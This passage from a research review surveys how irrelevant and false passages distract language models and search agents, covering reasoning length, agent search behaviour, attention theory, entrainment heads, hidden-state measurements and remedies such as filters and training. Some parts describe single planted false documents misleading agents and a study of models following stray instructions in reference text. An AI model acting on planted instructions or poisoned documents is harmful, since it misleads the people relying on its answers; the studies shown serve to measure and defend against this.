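| Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (2025) | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |

The models whose reasoning shrank most also lost the most accuracy, but five models are too few to show a general pattern. The relationship was weaker on graduate-level science questions. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning shrank by 44% and its accuracy fell by 3 points, while gpt-oss-120b's reasoning shrank by 66% and its accuracy fell by almost 21 points.

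Most of the reduction in reasoning length came from less checking. In a closer analysis of Qwen3-32B (2025) on easier mathematics problems, adding the Shakespeare text shortened the reasoning by 12% before the first candidate answer and by 36% after it. The model usually noted briefly that the extract was irrelevant and moved on, so it apparently had not mistaken Shakespeare for part of the problem.

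A further experiment separated the effect of the added text from the effect of the reasoning already written. The researchers took nearly finished reasoning, removed its last 64 tokens and let the model continue. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text in the prompt, and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of added text. Words that often introduce rechecking, such as "wait" and "but", became less than half as frequent with the added text. The reasoning up to the cut was identical, so the irrelevant text itself made the model stop sooner.

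The two sets of results are compatible. Lee and colleagues also found that longer distractors were associated with slightly shorter output. Greater length seems to make a model reason less, while close resemblance to the question makes it reason more, and accuracy falls in both cases.

Reasoning can still help a model find what it needs. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to count up to 20 target items scattered through a text. For one model, reasoning raised accuracy from 40.0% to 100% in texts of 1,000 tokens, but only from 3.3% to 33.3% in texts of 20,000 tokens.

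The benefit of reasoning also varies between models of one family. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) measured how well Qwen3 models ignored stray instructions inside reference text. Reasoning made conventional models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this. It improved all three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The smallest of those has 30 billion parameters, so total size alone doesn't explain the difference. Unlike an irrelevant fact, a stray instruction tells the model to do something.

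### Search agents with useless results

Lee and colleagues gave the NoisyBench models tools such as a retriever and a calculator. These agents did better than the same models without tools when the prompt was clean, but worse in all three conditions with distractors. The researchers attribute the worse results to too much trust in tool results and to early errors that influence later searches, though they did not test these explanations separately.

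*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the results of each agent search with a single document written by a language model. To produce an irrelevant document, the model wrote about a different question from the same dataset. Each of 12 systems answered 400 questions, half from HotpotQA and half from BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions demand persistent searching. Agents could search up to 100 times per question.

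The table covers six of the systems. GPT-5 mini (2025) ran at three levels of reasoning effort. DR-Tulu is an open research agent with 8 billion parameters, and the researchers also tested it with its reasoning switched off. The columns give the share of questions with each outcome when all, half or none of the documents were relevant.

| System | Correct, all relevant | Correct, half relevant | Correct, none relevant | Wrong, none relevant | Out of searches, none relevant |
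|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 71.0% | 62.7% | 31.2% | 24.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 81.0% | 75.8% | 31.2% | 23.2% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 63.2% | 57.2% | 24.0% | 5.2% | 70.0% |
| Search-R1 | 80.2% | 67.0% | 14.5% | 79.2% | 6.2% |
| DR-Tulu | 59.8% | 55.8% | 11.6% | 33.8% | 14.9% |
| DR-Tulu, no reasoning | 55.1% | 57.4% | 11.8% | 73.9% | 8.0% |

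When half the documents were irrelevant, GPT-5 mini lost 5 to 8 points, the smaller GPT-5 nano lost 3 to 6, and Search-R1 lost 13. An agent that gets a useless document can search again, and the two GPT-5 agents evidently did so with some success.

With no relevant documents, high effort cut GPT-5 mini's wrong answers to 5.2%, but mostly replaced them with searches that never ended. High effort also made the model miss some questions it could answer without searching. Without a search tool, GPT-5 mini answered about 32%, 34% and 35% of the questions correctly at low, medium and high effort, nearly all of them from HotpotQA. With irrelevant search results, it kept almost all of that accuracy at low effort but lost 11 percentage points at high effort.

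Reasoning had a similarly mixed effect on DR-Tulu. With reasoning on, the model gave far fewer wrong answers but did not give more correct ones. It failed to produce an answer in the required format in 36.1% of cases, compared with 3.3% with reasoning off.

The irrelevant documents in this test were easy to recognise because they concerned a different question. Documents with factual errors misled the agents more. DR-Tulu answered 59.1% of questions wrongly when every document was false, compared with 33.8% when every document was irrelevant. Real search results often fall between the two, covering the right subject but lacking the needed fact.

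In *RAGShaper*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2026) generated documents of this intermediate kind to train search agents. One type covers the right subject but the wrong version, such as a company's 2025 financial report when the question concerns 2024. Another holds only part of the answer, such as one year's profit when the question asks how many years the company has been profitable. An agent that stops searching at such a document has an answer that only looks complete. The trained agents scored well on ordinary question sets, but those scores do not measure how often such documents mislead them.

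### Newer agents and a single false document

The newest models in these agent studies are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, all from 2026. None of the experiments in this section tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so it remains uncertain how well the strongest models of late 2026 handle irrelevant search results.

*DRNOISE* (2026) tested those three models on 100 research tasks in a searchable collection that also held many documents from another benchmark. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document names the supplier outright, so the agent has to combine certificate entries with delivery records, which point to Brindle Components. In a second condition, the collection also contains a short trade review that wrongly names Orison Fabrication.

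| Model | Correct, original collection | Correct, one false document added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

The high scores in the first column suggest that these agents can work through a collection of mostly irrelevant documents. The sharp drop in the second column measures the effect of false rather than irrelevant material, because the added document gives a wrong answer.

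The false document also made the agents search less. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per task in the original collection and 4.5 after the false document was added. In *DeepStress*, by contrast, useless documents often kept agents searching longer. GPT-5.4 found at least one truthful record in every run with the false document, but it gathered a complete chain of evidence in only 16 of 100 runs. When the researchers put all the records in the prompt along with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly.

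## Why irrelevant passages change the answer: theory and internal measurements

Counting wrong answers shows that irrelevant passages distract a model, but not how. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which draw on earlier text through attention. An irrelevant passage can take attention away from the evidence, and it can supply a name that the model then repeats. Researchers have studied the first effect mainly with mathematics and the second by examining the internal computations of small open models.

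### How attention makes passages compete

A transformer processes a prompt in layers. In each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents what the model has computed about that token so far. Units called attention heads update this state with information from earlier tokens. Llama-3-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers.

For each earlier token, a head computes a score, which is a dot product, as in dense retrieval. The softmax function then turns the scores s₁ to sₙ into weights:

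wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The head uses these weights to average information from the earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state.

Attention weights add up to one, so a passage can gain weight only if other text loses it. As a simplified example, suppose a head gives each passage a single score. If the gold passage scores 3 and one irrelevant passage scores 0, the gold passage gets 95% of the weight. With twenty irrelevant passages that score 0, the gold passage's share drops to 50%. A single irrelevant passage that also scores 3 has the same effect.

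Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, proved more generally that the evidence's weight falls to zero if its score stays fixed while the number N of irrelevant tokens with independent scores keeps growing. For the evidence to keep half the weight, its score must exceed the average of the others by about ln N, which is about 7 for a thousand tokens and 14 for a million.

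### A theorem about the strongest distractor

In September 2026, Meysam Ghaffari and colleagues published a related theorem in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. It limits the accuracy of a model that must find one piece of evidence among competing items. The symbols are:

- N is the number of effective distractors, the items that score high enough to compete with the evidence.
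- S is the evidence's score, which never exceeds a limit γ.
- Z₁ to Z_N are the distractors' scores, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
- τ is the temperature, which divides every score before the softmax. A low temperature concentrates the weight on the highest scores.
- ρ is the share of attention that the evidence needs for the model to use it reliably.
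- a₀ is the highest accuracy the model can reach when the evidence gets less than ρ, for instance by guessing or from memory.

The evidence's share of attention is

α = exp(S/τ) / (exp(S/τ) + exp(Z₁/τ) + … + exp(Z_N/τ)),

and the accuracy A_N with N distractors satisfies

A_N ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) Φ(t)^N, where t = (γ + τ ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)) / σ.

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If ρ is one half, the logarithm is zero and t is γ/σ, the evidence's highest possible score in standard deviations.

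The proof uses only the highest-scoring distractor. If its score is at least tσ, that distractor alone reduces the evidence's share to ρ or less. The evidence's share can therefore exceed ρ only if all N distractors score below tσ. The scores are independent and each is below tσ with probability Φ(t), so all N are below it with probability Φ(t)^N. If at least one distractor scores tσ or more, accuracy is at most a₀.

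The table works this out for a₀ = 0. Its last column gives the t that would hold the bound at 0.87.

| Distractors N | Bound on accuracy at t = 3 | t needed for a bound of 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 3.6 |

For large N, the evidence's score must grow slowly, roughly as σ√(2 ln N). This is a minimum, because the proof leaves out the combined weight of all the other distractors. With σ and τ both equal to 1, a thousand distractors have a combined exponential weight of about 1,650, compared with 20 for evidence that scores 3, so the evidence would get about 1% of the attention. To get half, it would need a score of about 7.4, which is close to the ln N in the result from Mohsin and colleagues, whereas √(2 ln N) is 3.7.

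The theorem describes a single act of selection. A real model has many heads and layers, so one head may pick up evidence that another misses. The scores in a real prompt also depend on one another. Five passages about Baltimore, for example, would probably get similar scores. Most importantly, training can teach a model to score evidence far above everything else. The theorem doesn't give the value of γ for any particular model, so we can't use it to predict how many distractors that model will tolerate.

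### How well the theorem fits real models

Ghaffari and colleagues checked the assumptions on Gemma-3-4B (2025) and Llama-3-8B (2024). They hid a sentence with a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 ordinary sentences and recorded how much attention each sentence received. The scores did not follow a normal distribution, and with 100 sentences they were not independent. But Llama's highest distractor scores averaged 2.29, 2.63 and 2.96 standard units, close to the 2.45, 2.80 and 3.04 predicted by √(2 ln N). Gemma's averages were also close at 20 and 100 sentences, but at 50 its average was 4.18, far above the predicted 2.80. Gemma still found the code in all 30 trials, so the growth in its highest distractor scores did not cause errors.

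In another test, GPT-4o (2024) had to find one value in a passage from a novel. Several decoy sentences gave other values in the same phrasing. GPT-4o was right in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight out of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. Each wrong answer was a value from a decoy. Two errors in ten are weak evidence of a decline. Accuracy also stayed flat from 300 sentences on, which fits the theorem only if a₀ is about 0.78. A model that guessed among several values would be right far less often.

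A third test varied how many of 50 distractors copied the evidence sentence with a different number. One such distractor cut accuracy by about a third. The last column shows the accuracy expected from a random choice among the codes.

| Copies with a different number | Accuracy (15 trials each) | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
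| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

The results are close to what guessing would produce. Each copy contradicts the evidence, and nothing indicates which code is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. The test therefore shows little about irrelevant text.

The paper's comparison of distractor types avoids this problem by changing only the type of distractor. Each prompt held 300 short records, totaling about 20,000 tokens, and a question such as which castle belongs to Stannis Baratheon, a character in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. Both models in the table date from 2025.

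| The other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on unrelated objects | 100% | 100% |
| Other facts from the same fictional world | 100% | 100% |
| Same sentence pattern, clearly different characters | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Same sentence pattern, characters with the same surname | 100% | 98.3% |

Accuracy fell somewhat when records shared a sentence pattern, but not when they shared a fictional world. Only Claude's 11-point drop is statistically significant, and it comes from four wrong answers out of 36. More than a third of the calls to Claude failed for technical reasons. The recovery in the last row may be chance, since records with the same surname also share the sentence pattern and should be the hardest. The models may also have known some of the answers from training. GPT-4.1 cited the correct record every time, even for its three wrong answers, so it made those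 errors after finding the evidence.

In the most useful test, Ghaffari and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same 100 questions in prompts of increasing length. Each question required two paragraphs to answer, and the median number of documents rose from 29 to 3,711. Accuracy stayed between 65% and 68% up to 32,000 tokens and fell to 57% at 512,000. They then used a keyword search to cut each prompt to 16 documents. At the longest length, the search kept both required paragraphs for 79 questions. On those 79 questions, accuracy was 70.9% with the shortened prompt and 59.5% with the full one.

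Removing the distractors also shortened the prompt, so length could explain part of the gain. Over all 100 questions, the short prompt improved the score by only 2 points, because the search had discarded needed evidence for 21 of them.

### Models repeat what is in the prompt

Competition for attention can explain why a model overlooks the evidence, but not why it answers "Baltimore" in particular. Part of the reason is that models are more likely to produce a token once it has appeared in the prompt, even if it has nothing to do with the question. Jingcheng Niu and co-workers named this effect contextual entrainment in a 2025 paper, *Llama See, Llama Do*. They traced it in Llama-3.1-8B to a small set of attention heads and weakened it by setting those heads' output to zero.

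Niu and co-workers thought that each type of fact relied largely on its own heads. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) tested this on the same model with 19 types of fact. One of their prompts is "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence is true but irrelevant, and it makes "Tokyo" more likely as the next word.

Their measure starts from the margin M, the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its score for the distractor. The recovery R is the share of the lost margin that comes back when certain heads are off:

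R = (M with distractor, heads off − M with distractor) / (M without distractor − M with distractor)

If the distractor lowers the margin from 5 to 1 and switching off some heads raises it to 3, R is 0.5. Zheng and Shi counted only prompts where the model preferred the correct answer without the distractor and the distractor lowered the margin by at least 0.5. About 76% of their test prompts met both conditions.

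A search across all types of fact found 80 heads, about 8% of the total, with an average recovery of 1.46. Searches on one type at a time found sets with an average recovery of 1.40, and 75 of the 80 heads appeared in at least one of these sets. Random sets of heads had a recovery near zero or below. Most of the effect therefore comes from heads that work across many types of fact. Switching off the 80 heads also did less damage to ordinary fact completion than switching off the sets found for single types.

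Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the idea to whole sentences and to 26 models. They put "Paris is part of France." before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" and measured how much more likely the model became to reply with the Paris sentence. In Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all from 2023 or 2024, each token of such a sentence became about 7.5 times as likely on average. This figure covers both the base versions, which were trained only to continue text, and the instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests.

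The irrelevant sentence also lowered the accuracy of the three base models by 13 to 49 points. The instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama lost 6 to 7 points, and Mistral's lost none. Part of the loss in the base models may come from the form of their replies, since Gemma's base version did worse after a true sentence about another subject (7.6%) than after a false one about the subject itself (29.3%).

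Liu and Chu then searched for the responsible heads separately for each of 16 types of fact. The heads found in at least half of these searches formed a shared set, which contained 2% to 4% of each model's heads. The table shows results averaged over the six models. Entrainment is the rise in the average log-probability per token, so 2.02 corresponds to the factor of 7.5.

| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy without the sentence | Accuracy with the sentence |
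|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random set, same size as the shared set | 2.01 | −4.1 points | −1.8 points |
| Shared set | 1.11 | −2.3 points | +3.8 points |
| Separate set for each type of fact | 0.05 | −6.8 points | +1.4 points |

Switching off the shared heads nearly halved entrainment but recovered only 3.8 of the 16.8 points lost to the irrelevant sentence. Removing almost all entrainment recovered even less, perhaps because it also damaged the model's ability to answer without the sentence. Repetition evidently contributes to distraction in these models, but other causes probably matter too.

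None of these prompts contained a gold passage. In a retrieval system, the model often has to copy the correct answer from the prompt, and the same heads might help it do so. Switching them off could therefore prevent correct answers as well as wrong ones.

### What happens to the hidden states

In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li compared the hidden state of the last prompt token with and without a passage. They tested three models from 2025: Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B. GPT-5 labelled the search results as relevant or distracting (close to the question but unhelpful). Random passages came from the search results for another question.

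Random passages moved the model's hidden state the furthest, while relevant passages moved it little. The model abstained more often when its hidden state moved further. The table shows how the two versions of Gemma3-27B responded to trivia questions the model could answer without a passage.

| Passage | Base: correct | Base: wrong | Base: abstained | Tuned: correct | Tuned: wrong | Tuned: abstained |
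|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 90.4% | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| Distracting | 79.5% | 15.8% | 4.7% | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% |
| Random | 89.4% | 6.8% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% |

The tuned model almost always abstained after a random passage. It was more likely to answer after a distracting passage, but most of those answers were wrong. In Wu's test, related passages likewise made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini Pro more likely to answer. The base model rarely abstained, so instruction tuning accounts for most of the abstention. Tuning also stopped the model from using answers already stored in its parameters.

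Layer-by-layer measurements suggest why related passages are harder for a model to ignore than random ones. In Llama4-17B, the internal representations of prompts with random passages formed a separate group by layer 23. The representations of prompts with relevant passages and those with distracting passages overlapped until about layer 35 and never separated completely.

When the prompt held one relevant passage and three distracting ones, the hidden state stayed close to its position with the relevant passage alone. Yeh and Li conclude that a relevant passage anchors the model and lets it suppress noise. Their accuracy figures support a weaker claim, because adding three distracting passages lowered accuracy in all 24 combinations of model, question set and difficulty, by 9.6 points on average. Three random passages lowered it by 2.3 points. The plots reduce the hidden state from thousands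 of numbers to two, so they can easily miss a small change that determines the answer.

### Why attention weights do not show the cause

Lee and colleagues, who built NoisyBench, also measured attention in Qwen3-4B-Thinking (2025) as it worked on the cat-and-dog arithmetic problems from Gema and colleagues. The model attended much more to the irrelevant text when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

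This correlation has several possible explanations. Attention to the irrelevant numbers may have caused the error, or the model may have made a mistake first and then returned to those numbers. Some problems may also be both harder and more confusing. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a model may even attend to a sentence in order to reject it. An attention weight also shows how much information a head takes from a token, but not what later layers do with it.

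Researchers can test whether a particular connection inside a model affects its answer by blocking that connection, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the answer changes. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Back to the Question* with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model that answers questions about images. Each prompt held one relevant image and up to five irrelevant ones, so the results may not carry over to text passages.

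When five irrelevant images were added, attention to images rose only from 3.6% to 5.1% at the position from which the model produces its answer. This measurement leaves out the images' indirect influence, since the words of the question also draw information from the images, and the answer position draws on those words. In layers 9 to 17, blocking the path from irrelevant images to text corrected 47% of the errors that the images had caused and made 5% of the correct answers wrong. Blocking connections between images instead corrected 10% of the errors and made 57% of the correct answers wrong.

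Huynh and colleagues also separated the effect of content from the effect of length by replacing the irrelevant images with black ones of the same size. Across three models, five black images lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, while five irrelevant ones lowered it by 13.3. Telling Qwen2.5-VL which image to use recovered only 18% of the accuracy it had lost. The model could usually identify the right image, but the others still interfered with its answer.

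Switching off heads is also an intervention, so the entrainment results are better evidence of cause than the attention patterns in NoisyBench. But a model with missing parts may behave in ways the intact model never would. In Liu and Chu's test, for instance, switching off a random set of heads lowered accuracy by 4 points without affecting entrainment.

### A structural limit or a trainable habit

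Mohsin and colleagues see distraction in long prompts as partly structural. They call the gap between the length a model accepts and the length it can use a "mathematical necessity". Their proof supports this only for a model whose evidence scores do not rise as the prompt grows. It doesn't rule out raising those scores through training, and the lead they need over other scores only doubles as the prompt grows from a thousand tokens to a million.

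One of the causes they list comes from the training data. In a large collection of web text, fewer than 20% of the training pairs in a 2,048-token window were more than half a window apart. Models therefore get little training in using distant text, which developers could change by changing the data.

Other results suggest that distraction is largely a tendency that training can strengthen or weaken. In Liu and Chu's experiments, instruction tuning reduced the harm from irrelevant sentences. Fine-tuning made Huynh's model more accurate among irrelevant images and lowered its attention to them, and Lee and colleagues raised scores on NoisyBench by rewarding models for finding the useful text. These gains show that the original models had not reached a fixed limit, although they don't rule out one at a higher level of performance.

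The two explanations also apply to different situations. In Wu's test, a single related passage misled GPT-4 Turbo on some questions, so crowding by many competing passages can't explain those errors. Crowding more plausibly explains the results for BlockSearch, the small document-picking model whose accuracy collapsed in large collections and largely recovered with a shortlist. But BlockSearch had trained only on small collections, so the lack of training on large ones could also explain the collapse.

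A direct test would be to train a model to resist a hundred distractors and then give it ten thousand of the same kind. If its accuracy fell again, and kept falling after training on more distractors, that would favour a structural limit. If training on one number of distractors also helped with much larger numbers, distraction would look more like a learned habit.

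## Trials of remedies: prompts, filters and training

Researchers have tried to reduce distraction by rewording the prompt, filtering the passages, and training the model on prompts with irrelevant text. In trials from 2023 to 2026, rewording usually changed little. Filters and training helped more, but both can make a system worse at using good passages. A remedy therefore needs separate tests with and without the evidence in the prompt, but several published trials cover only one case or mix the two.

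### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant passages

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each prompt held five irrelevant passages (one unrelated, one partially related and three related) and two relevant ones, the gold passage and the model's own memory written out as text. The baseline was their usual multiple-choice prompt. They give the results as a chart without exact figures:

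- Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the misrepresentation ratio (MR).
- Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" improved the results marginally.
- Adding worked examples, in which each passage carried the label "relevant" or "irrelevant", raised MR.

The question about Åkerö Castle shows how reasoning can backfire. With the baseline prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept its memory answer, Axel Oxenstierna. When told to think step by step, it rejected Oxenstierna because the text said that he built the castle, not that he "founded" it. It also rejected the correct answer, Carl Gustaf Tessin, because he bought the estate later, and chose Carl Gustaf Wrangel, whom the irrelevant passages linked only to Swedish estates in general. The model held the two supported answers to a stricter standard than the unsupported one. Oxenstierna and Wrangel are both wrong, so the switch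 raised MR without lowering accuracy.

The labelled examples may have failed partly because of their labels. In one example, about where the entomologist Alfred Jefferis Turner was born, the passages labelled relevant include both one about London, apparently the model's memory text, and one that gives his birthplace as Canton. These labels fit Wu's definition of relevance, but labelling two conflicting passages as relevant does little to show a model which one to trust.

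Lee and colleagues, who built NoisyBench, tested a different prompt on three open reasoning models from 2025, with a layout meant to help a model find and use information in a large collection inside the prompt. With hard negatives present, the average score on the three retrieval tasks rose from 26.5% to 27.7% for Qwen3-4B and fell from 18.4% to 17.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it rose from 48.3% to 52.8%, with gains on all three tasks. A more capable model may benefit more from a better prompt, but the evidence comes from only one model and a prompt that Wu did not test. The step-by-step instruction matters less for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps anyway.

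Lee and colleagues also tried three automatic methods that revise the prompt or keep notes for the model, but none helped noticeably. The methods themselves rely on a language model, so noise can mislead them too, and they sometimes discarded information the task required.

The instructions in *RAG-Stress* had larger effects, but they told the model whether it was allowed to override the documents, which is clearer than asking it to ignore anything irrelevant.

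### Filtering passages before the model answers

In 2023, Ori Yoran and co-workers described a simple filter in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*. The system first answers the question with the retrieved passage in the prompt. An entailment model then checks whether the passage implies the question and answer together. If it doesn't, the system discards the passage and answers without retrieval.

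Suppose a model is asked where Julius Erving was born, reads a passage about a memorable game of his, and answers "Baltimore". The system checks whether the passage implies that Erving was born there. It does not, so the system returns to the answer the model gave from memory. A false passage that named Baltimore as his birthplace would pass this check.

The filter kept retrieval from making answers worse, but it also discarded useful passages. Such errors are likely with questions that combine several facts, because a necessary passage may not imply the answer on its own.

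*Sieve and Sage*, published in September 2026, describes a system that rejects whole sets of passages instead of single ones. The "Sieve" is a classifier with 149 million parameters that reads the question and five passages. If it estimates at least a 50% chance that the set contains misleading text, the system abstains. Otherwise the set goes to the "Sage", Llama-3-8B (2024), which the researchers trained to answer from the evidence or abstain if there is none.

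The next table compares it with DTA-chatQA, a system trained to abstain, on 491 medical prompts. Of these, 116 contained usable evidence and no misleading passage. For the other 375, the correct response was to abstain.

| Result on medical prompts | DTA-chatQA | Sieve and Sage |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions attempted | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| Attempts that were correct | 50.9% | 46.0% |
| Wrong answers, all prompts | 319 | 140 |
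| Correct abstentions, all prompts | 108 | 289 |

The filter cut wrong answers by more than half, but it also reduced correct ones. The share of answerable questions answered correctly, which is the product of the first two rows, fell from about 47% to 40%. The system was also faster because it often skipped the large model. On another question set, NQ-google, it took 380 milliseconds per question, compared with 756 for DTA-chatQA.

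The largest gain in the paper is in "system accuracy" on NQ-google, which rises from 10.2% for an untrained model to 79.6%. This measure counts abstention as correct whenever a set contains misleading text, even though every such set also contains the evidence. Answering is correct for only 51 of the 226 prompts, so a system that declined every question would score 77.4%. On the medical prompts it would score 76.4%, above the 68.2% of *Sieve and Sage*. The researchers also report how well each system tells usable, missing and misleading evidence apart, which constant abstention would not improve. *Sieve and Sage* does much better on that measure, though DTA-chatQA has only one way to abstain and so cannot signal whether evidence is missing or misleading.

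Most of the misleading passages in these tests are false, not merely irrelevant. "Conflicting" passages replace the correct answer with a wrong one, for instance by calling Taipei 101 the tallest building in the world. "Negated" passages deny the correct answer. Only the "adversarial" passages, which move the statement to a different subject, fit the definition of an irrelevant passage. Adversarial passages appear in 28 of the 126 misleading sets in NQ-google and 69 of the 216 medical ones.

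The researchers trained the Sieve on conflicting passages alone. When they applied a version trained on general questions to the medical prompts, it caught 63% of the sets with adversarial passages and wrongly rejected 15% of the answerable sets. Further training on questions from another biomedical dataset improved these figures to 96% and 4%. They trained the system on sets of five passages, and its accuracy on NQ-google fell from 79.6% to about 66% with three passages and 67% with seven.

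Rejecting a whole set of documents can throw away evidence that a model would have used. In a separate check, an untrained model answered 32.4% of questions correctly from ordinary answerable sets. When the researchers changed one document into a negated passage, accuracy rose to 54.7%, probably because the negated passage repeats the correct answer while denying it. The Sieve is supposed to reject sets altered this way.

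A less wasteful approach is to find the distracting passage and remove it. When the Sieve flagged a set, the researchers removed each of the five passages in turn, tested what remained and sent the cleaned set to the Sage. On 113 flagged NQ-google prompts, they report 86.7% accuracy with this step and 24.7% without it. The second figure is hard to interpret because the system had abstained on all of these prompts, but the first suggests that many rejected sets were recoverable.

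### Filtering inside the model

A filter can also reduce the influence of individual tokens. In *ReFilter*, Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026) keep the retrieved passages out of the prompt. A separate encoder turns each token of the passages into a list of numbers, and a small added component controls how much of each list reaches the language model.

For token j, with features cⱼ, the component computes a gate

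γⱼ = σ(w · [cⱼ, h] + a),

where h is the model's hidden state at the end of the question, [cⱼ, h] joins the two lists, and training sets w and a. The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so a token with a gate near 0 contributes almost nothing. The system multiplies the gate by a learned weight μⱼ for the token's position, adds up the results and updates the hidden state:

h′ = h + α · LayerNorm(Σ μⱼγⱼcⱼ).

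LayerNorm rescales the sum to a standard size, and α controls how strongly the passages affect the model. During training, a penalty on the average gate value makes the component less likely to let everything through.

Unlike attention weights, the gates don't have to add up to one. In principle, ten useful tokens can all have gates near 1, and an irrelevant token with a gate near 0 doesn't reduce their weight. But the rescaling brings back some competition between tokens. If many irrelevant tokens get moderate gates, they can still dominate the sum.

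ReFilter was tested on four models from 2024 with up to 14 billion parameters, using three passages of 256 tokens per question. Answers were scored by their word overlap with the reference. Averaged over four question sets, Llama-3-8B scored 35.1 with ReFilter, 2.4 points more than with PRAG, a method that converts passages into extra model parameters. Qwen2.5-14B scored 33.3 with no retrieval, 32.4 with PRAG and 35.6 with ReFilter, so PRAG did worse than no retrieval and ReFilter gained only 2.3 points over it.

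Removing the token weights from the smallest Qwen model lowered its average from 25.2 to 22.2, so selecting tokens contributes to the result. These averages combine questions for which the search found evidence with those for which it didn't, so they don't measure how much of the gain comes from ignoring irrelevant text. ReFilter requires access to a model's hidden states, so an operator could not add it to a commercial model available only through a text interface.

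### Training on good and bad passages

Because their filter also discarded useful passages, Yoran and co-workers proposed training the model instead. They fine-tuned Llama2-13B, a 2023 model, to give the correct answer to questions paired with a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. They found that about 1,000 examples were enough to make the model more resistant to irrelevant passages while maintaining its performance with relevant ones.

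Wu and colleagues tested one of these fine-tuned models on 100 of their own questions with related passages. Its MR was 25%, compared with 61% for the original Llama2-13B, a difference far larger than chance would produce in a sample of 100. The test did not include evidence, though, so it could not show whether the model had become worse at using good passages.

In 2025, Amiraz and colleagues trained two 2024 models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 800 questions from Natural Questions with five passages each. One training set used the top five search results, and another used the top five after reranking. The "hard" set used passages with the highest distracting effect. Half of its prompts contained one relevant passage and four hard ones, and the other half contained five hard passages and no evidence. The target was always the correct answer.

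The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on other questions. The test prompts were an equal mixture of the three kinds used in training.

| Test questions | No evidence: untrained | No evidence: reranked | No evidence: hard | Evidence: untrained | Evidence: reranked | Evidence: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 12.8% | 19.9% | 32.0% | 56.7% | 63.2% | 59.8% |
| PopQA | 8.7% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 61.3% | 75.1% | 71.2% |
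| TriviaQA | 39.8% | 58.4% | 68.9% | 86.4% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| WebQuestions | 19.0% | 30.4% | 36.8% | 53.8% | 59.6% | 59.7% |

On Natural Questions, hard training raised the reranked result by 12.1 points when the evidence was missing and lowered it by 3.4 points when the evidence was present. On PopQA, the gain was 3.6 points and the loss 3.9. On TriviaQA and WebQuestions, the gain came with almost no loss. The smaller model benefited more, because outside Natural Questions hard training raised its accuracy both with and without evidence, by as much as 21 points on TriviaQA when the evidence was missing.

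Training the smaller model on ordinary search results lowered its accuracy on Natural Questions without evidence from 15.2% to 13.3%, and training on reranked results lowered it to 11.5%.

Without evidence in the prompt, a model can answer correctly only from memory or by luck. The hard training therefore mainly teaches a model to rely on memory when the passages are useless. Every training prompt has an answer as its target, so the training does not teach abstention and is unsuitable for an operator who wants the system to decline in such cases. Even after hard training, Llama-3.1-8B failed to give the correct answer to 68% of the Natural Questions prompts without evidence.

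It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from the passages being harder, because the hard set, unlike the others, was designed so that exactly half of its prompts contain no evidence. Training on ordinary search results with the same share of such prompts would separate the two effects.

### Rewarding a model for finding the evidence

Lee and colleagues compared supervised training with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. All the training used NoisyInstruct, a dataset they built for the purpose. Each prompt contains a question, either alone or with a helpful hint, a distractor, or both.

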